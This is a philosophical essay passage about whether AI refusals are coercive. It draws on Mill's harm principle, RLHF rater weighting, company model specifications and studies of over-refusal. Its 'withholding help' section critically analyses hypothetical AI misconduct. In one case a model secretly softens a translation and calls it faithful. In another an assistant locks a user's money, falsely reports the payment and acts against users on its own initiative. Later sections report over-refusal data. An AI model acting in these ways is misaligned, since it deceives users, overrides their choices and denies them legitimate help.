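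*Are Markets Coercive?* argues that Hale's reasoning would count too many refusals as coercion. The law protects people's bodies as well as their property, so a person who refuses to donate a kidney would be coercing the dying patient who needs it. Hale might answer that coercion means inducing someone to act, and that a person who refuses outright, like the owner of the sacred spring, doesn't induce anyone to do anything. But he would still have to say that a person who names a price for the kidney is coercing the patient.

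Hale's concept of coercion is too broad for the harm principle. If every seller who sets a price coerces the buyer, society could let shopkeepers charge for lamps only when doing so prevents harm, and Mill plainly didn't mean that. Hale's account is more useful as a reminder that force backs many peaceful refusals. If nobody will hire the carpenter or sell him bread, and he takes a loaf, a constable will arrest him, so the state helps make the boycott effective even if no official joined it.

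### Power that nobody uses

On the accounts of Nozick, Wertheimer and Hayek, the owner of the spring coerces nobody as long as he sells water cheaply and demands nothing else. The philosopher Philip Pettit, in *Republicanism* (1997), argues that people in the settlers' position are still unfree, because someone who can interfere in their lives at will dominates them even if he never interferes. A slave with a kindly master may do as he pleases for years, but only because the master allows it. The settlers also depend on the owner's goodwill, so they may laugh at his jokes and keep their political opinions to themselves, although he has never asked them to.

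Mill came close to this thought when he wrote about marriage. The law of his time gave a wife's property to her husband and compelled her to live with him. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he saw "some ground for regarding every act done by her as done under coercion", and he did not make an exception for women whose husbands were kind.

Keeping coercion and domination apart is clearer, though, because they call for different remedies. A law against threats would not help the settlers while the well's owner is generous, since he has not threatened anyone. A second well would help them, as would a legal right to buy water at a fixed price. A shopkeeper with ten competitors, by contrast, can turn customers away on a whim without having much power over any of them.

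Domination also makes coercion harder to detect. Wertheimer notes that a doctor's threat may be unspoken, and that a patient may join a study because she wrongly believes her care depends on joining. When one person depends heavily on another, both may know what the stronger one wants without either mentioning it.

### Conditions for coercive refusal

Four features of a refusal bear on whether it is coercive:

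- **A demand.** The person refusing wants something done or not done, and makes the service depend on it, openly or tacitly.
- **A duty to serve.** The other person already has a claim to the service, as a patient has to treatment.
- **Control of something essential.** The other person needs the service and cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. This can make a demand coercive even if nobody owed the service beforehand.
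- **Coordination meant to punish.** People who could each have declined separately agree to refuse together, so that the person suffers for what he has done.

Refusing to serve someone unless they meet a demand is usually coercive only if another feature is present, such as a lack of alternatives. A coal merchant who won't supply a widow until she does what he wants coerces her if she has no other way to heat her house, but not if three rivals would deliver tomorrow. Coordinated punishment can be coercive without a stated demand, because everyone can see which conduct the group is punishing.

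Whether the coercion is justified is a separate question, as the case of the dishonest miller shows. A library that declines to buy a book makes no demand of its readers. If it suspends a reader's membership until the reader gives up such books at home, it tries to control self-regarding conduct by withholding a service it owes to all its members, and the harm principle forbids that.

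## AI systems that discount preferences or decline requests

Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, decide during training how far the preferences of raters and the public will shape a model's behaviour. They also decide how the model should treat requests once it is in use, some of which it declines.

Writers on AI have mostly used Mill's principle to set out what an AI system should be willing to do for its users. They have less often used it to ask whose wants count in training, and how much, or whether a refusal coerces the person who asked.

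### Mill's principle as a limit on what users may ask for

AI alignment means getting AI systems to act in line with human goals or values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) compares six things a system might follow: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, or moral values. Revealed preferences are a poor guide because people want things that harm them, and because people who have had little lower their expectations. Some preferences also concern other people's private behaviour or are malicious, and even a well-informed person can want to hurt someone.

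Gabriel gives the harm principle as an example of the last option, moral values. The principle lets a person direct the system within a fixed constraint against harming others. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) give a rough version for AI systems, in which users may do whatever they like with the technology except harm other people. They think several commentators have used this idea without naming it, and they quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wanted "broad bounds set by society that are hard to break, and then user choice".

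Mill's harm principle protects adults from interference but gives them no right to anyone's help. If the AI version means that an assistant should do whatever harms nobody, it gives users a right to help that Mill's principle does not. A company whose model refuses to write rude limericks would violate the AI version but not Mill's. The AI version may still be a good rule for a company to adopt, but it needs a different justification, such as the value of a useful tool or people's dependence on it.

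Altman's "bounds set by society" are closer to Mill's subject. If a legislature forbids developers to answer certain questions, it uses force against them, and Mill would ask what harm to others the law prevents.

The AI version also depends on what counts as harm. Gabriel and colleagues define harm as consequences that injure particular people or set back important interests in which they have rights. They also discuss an influential framework under which assistants should be helpful, honest and harmless, where being harmless includes avoiding offence. Mill did not count offence at other people's opinions or tastes as harm, so a developer who treated harmlessness as Mill's principle would make an assistant that declines too many requests. For example, the assistant might refuse to write a joke about bishops because some churchgoers would dislike it.

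Even with a settled definition, Gabriel and colleagues ask "who decides and on what basis". They answer that the principles should come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people should actively endorse them. Gabriel had argued earlier that the main task is to find a fair way of choosing principles for people who disagree about morality, not to discover the true moral theory. In practice, developers make many of these choices privately, drawing on policy guidelines, legal protocols and human rights documents. In this they resemble the council of planters that wrote its own list of harmful preferences, although developers can lose customers over their choices.

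### Whose judgements shape a model

Gabriel asks whether a system that learns values from human behaviour should learn from everyone or leave out people who are "manifestly unethical" or unreasonable. The harm principle, applied as a limit on users, does not answer this question about whose preferences to filter out.

Many developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare pairs of answers and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports that, with many raters, this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. The rule ignores how strong people's preferences are, so it would close the pond on Sundays, as a majority vote would.

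The same paper argues against giving every rater's answer equal weight. In its example, a developer asks people whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Although this is good evidence of what they would enjoy, it does little to establish whether the developer ought to build the model. The paper suggests that copyright holders might have a veto. For judgements about harm, a developer might choose raters from the people most directly affected, or give all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

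Suppose ten raters compare two jokes. Eight prefer the first, which demeans deaf people, and the other two, who are deaf, prefer the second. With equal weights, the first joke wins 8 to 2. If the deaf raters' answers count five times as much, the second wins 10 to 8.

Harm plays a different role here than in the exclusionary rule. Raters at risk of harm get more weight, and the other eight keep theirs. Those eight need not have harmful wishes, and may just miss an insult that the deaf raters recognise at once. The paper favours affected raters partly because they tend to know more about the effects.

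A rater who marks an answer as harmless is making a judgement, which may have little to do with what she wants. Discounting that judgement can make sense if she is poorly placed to assess the harm. Mill accepted something similar when he wanted each voter's opinion counted "at its worth". This reasoning does not extend to what people want for their own lives, because a person's wish to swim cannot be mistaken in the way that her judgement of an answer's effects can.

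Giving all the weight to the strongest objector is riskier. If Cora hated Sunday swimming more than anyone enjoyed it, her objection would decide what the model told swimmers. This makes sense only if someone has already distinguished harm from dislike.

Raters like Cora could affect a model even if their ratings carried no special weight. As Gabriel and colleagues point out, raters' preferences may determine how a model treats people unlike them, and combining the ratings can favour the majority of raters. Suppose most raters are strict Sabbatarians who mark down every useful answer about where to swim on a Sunday. The model might then decline to help a million swimmers whom the raters will never meet. Mill's principle would not forbid this, since nobody would force the swimmers out of the water, but the meddling rule would forbid it because the raters' preferences are about other people's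 self-regarding conduct.

A developer might prefer to give users firm rights instead of adjusting weights. Gabriel thinks this may be technically hard, because a system trained to maximise reward fits moral theories that maximise a total better than theories based on rights. If training only penalises violating a right, a large enough reward can outweigh the penalty, just as the preferences of enough neighbours could outweigh the reader's in an ordinary sum.

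Some developers and researchers have tried to widen the group that chooses a model's principles. Gabriel and colleagues describe projects that ask representative samples of the public, or the communities most affected, to help write them. These projects address who decides, but if most people in a town disliked Sunday swimming, most people in a representative sample of the town would dislike it too.

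### Risk to the user and risk to others

Suppose a climber asks a model to help plan a solo winter ascent, and a factory owner asks how to secretly dump waste in a river. Under Mill's principle, society may stop the factory owner but may only advise the climber. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents about how they want their models to behave, and neither sets exactly the same limits as Mill.

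OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists, as one of the company's goals, preventing its models from causing serious harm "to users or others". Mill would have separated harm to users from harm to others. OpenAI's goal gives it a reason for caution with both requests, although the climber risks only his own life.

Other statements by OpenAI favour the climber. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Model Spec and the applicable instructions from OpenAI, developers and users, and defends this arrangement by appeal to human autonomy and intellectual freedom. An earlier announcement, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, describes a section of rules that balances users' autonomy with precautions against facilitating harm or abuse. OpenAI intended that section to cover every reason its models should refuse a request.

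OpenAI updated its Model Spec on 18 August 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the changes include clearer principles on how models should relate to teenagers and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Special care with teenagers is compatible with Mill's principle, which covers only adults.

Anthropic gives its model more room for judgement. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) asks Claude to be "exceptionally helpful" while also being honest, thoughtful and caring about the world. In a summary, Anthropic says it wants Claude to weigh the values at stake when avoiding harm, and adds a list of hard constraints, such as never giving significant help to a bioweapons attack. These constraints work like Goodin's output filter, because no benefit to the user can outweigh them. A request like the climber's calls for weighing his safety against his freedom, which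 Mill did not do when the question was whether to compel an adult.

The companies also differ on how far a model should act on moral aims of its own. OpenAI describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Anthropic wants Claude to be "a good, wise, and virtuous agent". OpenAI's approach makes it easier to hold the company responsible for a refusal. Anthropic's might handle unforeseen requests better, but it makes each refusal depend more on the model's own assessment. Anthropic wrote its document for its general-access models, and some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

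OpenAI also wants to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm, which is a separate goal from protecting users or third parties. It might refuse a request for this reason, much as a shopkeeper might decline to stock fireworks for fear of a lawsuit. Mill's principle allows such refusals because they force nobody to do anything, but it would be misleading to present them as applications of the harm principle.

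Caution with the climber does not violate Mill's principle either, since the climber can still buy a map and go. But it can be paternalistic in Quong's sense, which requires only that someone aims at another person's good and doubts his ability to pursue it. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, set out when paternalism towards a competent adult is justified. In their example, a man deep in conversation boards the downtown train by mistake, and a friend who knows he wants to go uptown drags him off. They give four conditions:

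1. The friend knows what the man would choose if he could make an informed and considered choice by his own values.
2. The man is ignorant of some fact that would change his choice.
3. There is no way to tell him in time for him to choose for himself.
4. The burdens on him do not outweigh the risk he would otherwise run.

An assistant in a written conversation will rarely meet the third condition, because it can tell the climber about avalanches. If he still wants the route, his ignorance no longer justifies overriding him. The conditions do seem too strict for a refusal, which interferes with him much less than pulling him off a train. But a refusal based only on his own safety still needs some explanation of why a warning would not be enough.

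### Five ways of withholding help

Whether a refusal is coercive depends mainly on whether it comes with a demand, whether the person has a claim to the service, whether they need it and can get it elsewhere, and whether they face a coordinated punishment. AI systems and the people who control them can also withhold help in ways that are wrong for reasons other than coercion.

| Case | Who acts | Coercion | Deception | Paternalism |
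|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open refusal with alternatives | The developer, through the model | No | No | Only if the aim is to protect the user |
| Refusal where no substitute exists | The developer, through the model | Only with a demand | No | Only if the aim is to protect the user |
| Hidden poor work | The model | No | Yes | Only if the aim is to protect the user |
| Acting against the user | The model, or a developer who designed it to do so | If it blocks or threatens the user | If it hides what it does | If the aim is the user's own good |
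| Access removed by government order | The government | Yes, of the developer | No | Only if the aim is to protect users |

Suppose a reader asks a model to summarise a scandalous novel, and the model openly declines and suggests a library. The developer is responsible for the refusal because it chose the policy or trained the model in a way that produced it. The refusal is neither coercion nor deception, since the developer demands nothing of the reader and hides nothing. Adding a lecture on the novel's morals wouldn't change this, because Mill allowed people to remonstrate with those whose conduct they disliked. The answer would change if the developer suspended the reader's account until the reader promised to give up such books, because that would be a demand about self-regarding conduct, though a weak one if another company offered the same service.

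**No substitute.** Suppose a blind man uses an assistant on his phone to read his letters aloud, and the developer, worried about lawsuits, stops it from reading medical letters. No other product can do the job. London and Heidari propose a condition that helps here. They hold that an interaction with a person is permissible only if

for every *b* in M(Q), there is some *b*′ in Q′ such that v(*b*′) ≥ v(*b*)

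Q is the set of ways of living open to the person before the interaction, and Q′ is the set afterwards. M(Q) contains the ways of living that are best by his own standards, which *v* measures, possibly on several scales. The interaction may remove options, but it must leave him something at least as good as each of the best lives he could have led before.

If the blind man's best life involves managing his own treatment in private, the developer's change violates the condition. If the developer had never offered to read medical letters, there would be no violation, because Q would never have contained that life. The condition uses the moment before the decision as its baseline. London and Heidari note that when people rely on a system for important tasks, their reliance itself makes the stakes high. This is a good reason to give the blind man plenty of notice, but a strict rule against disrupting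 such reliance seems too demanding, since a company could never withdraw a feature that somebody had built his life around.

The refusal may wrong him, but it does not coerce him, because the developer is not trying to make him do anything. The developer would be coercing him if it offered to keep reading his letters only on condition that he stopped criticising the company in public.

Instead of refusing a request, a model can do the work poorly and hide that it has done so. Suppose a historian asks a model to translate wartime propaganda, and the developer has trained the model to avoid hateful language. The model tones down the worst passages and presents the result as a faithful translation.

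This deceives the historian, who trusts the translation, has no reason to look for another one, and may conclude that the propaganda was milder than it was. If the model had refused openly, the historian could have hired a translator. Similarly, a carpenter who disapproves of a customer may turn the job down, but he may not accept it and secretly build a weak table.

If the developer neither wanted the false translation nor knew about it, the model is the agent in a way that it is not when it openly refuses. The developer is still responsible for the training that led to the false translation. Toning down the passages would be paternalistic only if the aim was to spare the historian's feelings.

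**Acting against the user.** Some assistants can spend money for their users. Suppose a woman tells one to pay the deposit on a motorcycle, but because motorcycles are dangerous, it instead locks her money in an account for a year. This is both paternalistic and coercive, because the assistant has blocked her from using her own money as she wished. The transfer fails London and Heidari's third condition, because the assistant could have warned her instead. If the assistant tells her that the payment went through, it also deceives her.

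The case is harder if the user means to hurt someone else. Suppose a man asks an assistant for help poisoning his neighbour's dog, and the assistant writes to warn the neighbour. Mill's principle allows the use of power to prevent harm to others, but it does not settle who may use that power, and nobody has given the assistant police powers. The assistant may also have misunderstood the request, which could be research for a crime novel. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests a more modest response, in which a good assistant might try to dissuade a user who wishes harm out of anger, and might refuse if asked to harm others directly.

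Suppose a government orders a developer to withdraw its most advanced model and threatens to prosecute the company if it does not. The government is coercing the developer, so customers who lose the model would be wrong to blame the company for declining to serve them.

Mill's principle applies directly to a government order to withdraw an AI model, and it protects the company's customers as well as the company. Mill objected to bans on selling alcohol and poisons more because they restricted the buyer's liberty than because they restricted the seller's. The government would therefore need to show that withdrawing the model would prevent harm to others. Gabriel and colleagues count a system as misaligned if it unduly limits users' freedom for a collective goal such as national security.

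The government might instead ask the developer to limit the model's release. Although a request is not a threat, a company that knows an agency can take its products off the market may comply anyway, much as the settlers laughed at the spring owner's jokes.

### What studies of refusals have found

The strongest evidence that models decline too much comes from requests to break rules. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) classifies the reasons a rule may not deserve compliance. The body that imposed it may lack authority, its content may be unjust or absurd, someone may apply it unfairly, or the user may have a good reason for an exception. The paper combines these reasons with 19 kinds of authority, from national governments to landlords and clubs, and adds control cases in which the rule is just, legitimate and well applied.

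A language model generated the requests, such as one from a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. Automated checks removed implausible cases and those in which a reasonable person might defend the rule, leaving 1,290. The researchers tested 18 model configurations from seven families on these cases, and another model classified the answers. In a sample of 200 answers, its classifications of whether the models had helped closely matched those of two human reviewers.

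| | Share of answers that gave usable help |
|---|---|
| All rules that did not deserve compliance | 24.6% |
| The same, where the answer required no independently dangerous knowledge | 40.4% |
| Control cases | 4.2% |

The first figure comes from 19,430 answers. The remaining 75.4% include outright refusals and what the researchers call deflections, in which the model offers sympathy or general information but the user still cannot do what he asked. Some of those deflections may have been sensible advice. The models distinguished somewhat between good and bad rules, helping about six times as often when the rule did not deserve compliance.

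Models that understood the problem with a rule did not reliably help. The model examined whether the rule had a claim to obedience in 57.5% of the answers about rules that didn't deserve it, and in more than half of the answers that gave no usable help. The human reviewers thought the classifier overcounted such answers, so the true share is probably lower.

These refusals are hard to defend by the harm principle, because breaking a rule does not necessarily harm anyone. A tenant who hides a harmless cat from a landlord with an absurd pet rule hurts nobody. But Pattison and colleagues tested whether the rule deserved obedience, which is a different question from Mill's, since a user can evade an unjust rule in a way that injures a third party. Their classifier labeled about 70% of the answers without usable help as mentioning some harm independent of the rule, though they think that figure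 is too high.

Models' refusals also tend to include moral judgements. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, gave 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. The models complied fully with 17% of the prompts and partly with 4%. When they did not comply, most models usually gave ethical reasons, such as the request's harm or illegality, rather than citing company policy or a lack of ability.

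When a model declines a request by citing its developer's policy, it attributes the decision to the developer. If it instead calls the request wrong, it presents the judgement as its own and blames the user. This ethical explanation is also slightly misleading if the developer's real concern is its reputation. Li and colleagues worry that negative judgements may shame or provoke people in sensitive situations. They also cite earlier studies in which users disliked brief or unexplained refusals more than answers that offered safe information.

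Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, measured users' reactions on a larger scale, using data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. Pasch trained a classifier on 3,500 hand-labelled answers and applied it to nearly 50,000 comparisons.

| Type of answer | Share of comparisons won | Share won against a normal answer |
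|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 36% | |
| Refusal for technical reasons | 16% | 13% |
| Refusal for ethical reasons | 8% | 4% |

Users judged refusals less harshly when the request was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed what they asked.

The votes show that people dislike refusals, especially when the reason is ethical, but not that the refusals were mistaken. A burglar will vote for the model that explains how to open a lock, and the homeowner has no vote. A developer who trained a model on such votes with equal weights would count the burglar's preference in full and leave out the victim's loss, which even a sum of utility would include. Pasch's figures are therefore more useful for deciding how a model should decline a request than when it should.

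### Whether AI providers own the only spring

Hayek's spring owner had power over the settlers because they had nowhere else to get water. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer the strongest public models, and a user who needs one of them might seem to be in a similar position.

The best argument for the comparison with Hayek's example is that reliance on AI can erode the alternatives. Pattison and colleagues point out that people used to learn how to deal with unjust or absurd rules from public forums, where questions and answers formed a shared archive. If users take these questions to chatbots instead, the archive stops growing, and a refusal that did little harm at first may leave later users with nowhere else to ask. The provider's own success would then help to remove the alternatives, perhaps without the provider intending it, whereas in Hayek's example the other wells dry up by chance.

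Having several providers does not help much if they all refuse the same things. Suppose five models each decline three out of four requests of a certain kind. If their refusals are independent, a user who tries all five will get help with about 76% of these requests. If they all decline the same ones, she will get help with only 25%, the same as if she had tried one model. Companies that fear the same lawsuits and use similar training methods may well end up with similar refusals, even without an agreement like the one against the carpenter.

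The share of undeserving rules that the models helped users evade ranged from 7.7% for one version of GPT-5.4 to 58.0% for xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 also helped in 33.5% of the control cases, so it was more permissive with good and bad rules alike. That makes it a worse judge of rules, but users can still turn to it when other models refuse.

Open-weight models are another alternative, because anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. A developer cannot easily withdraw a copy that someone already has. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best proprietary ones, which matters little for summarising a novel but more for work at the limit of what AI can do.

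There is some evidence that refusals lead users to open-source models. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used votes from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) to estimate how people choose between models when some may refuse. Proprietary models gave better answers and held larger market shares, but they refused more often, so lower-quality open-source models could compete for users with risky requests.

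Switching models is easier on a website that shows two answers side by side than in ordinary life. If one model won't write a novelist's scene, the novelist can paste the request into another in a minute. But a clinic that has built its records system around a single model might need months to replace it, so it is much more vulnerable if the provider attaches new demands to the service. Whether a provider resembles the owner of the spring therefore depends on the customer and the task as well as the number of companies. The resemblance is weak for most users and most requests.

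Kireyev and Vitorino find that if a government required every model to follow the same moderation policy, the market might concentrate further around proprietary models, because open-source models would lose the requests they now compete for. Users would then face the same refusals everywhere because of the law. Mill's principle does not require any one company to answer the reader's question about a novel, but it would forbid a law that stopped every company from answering, unless the answer harmed somebody else.
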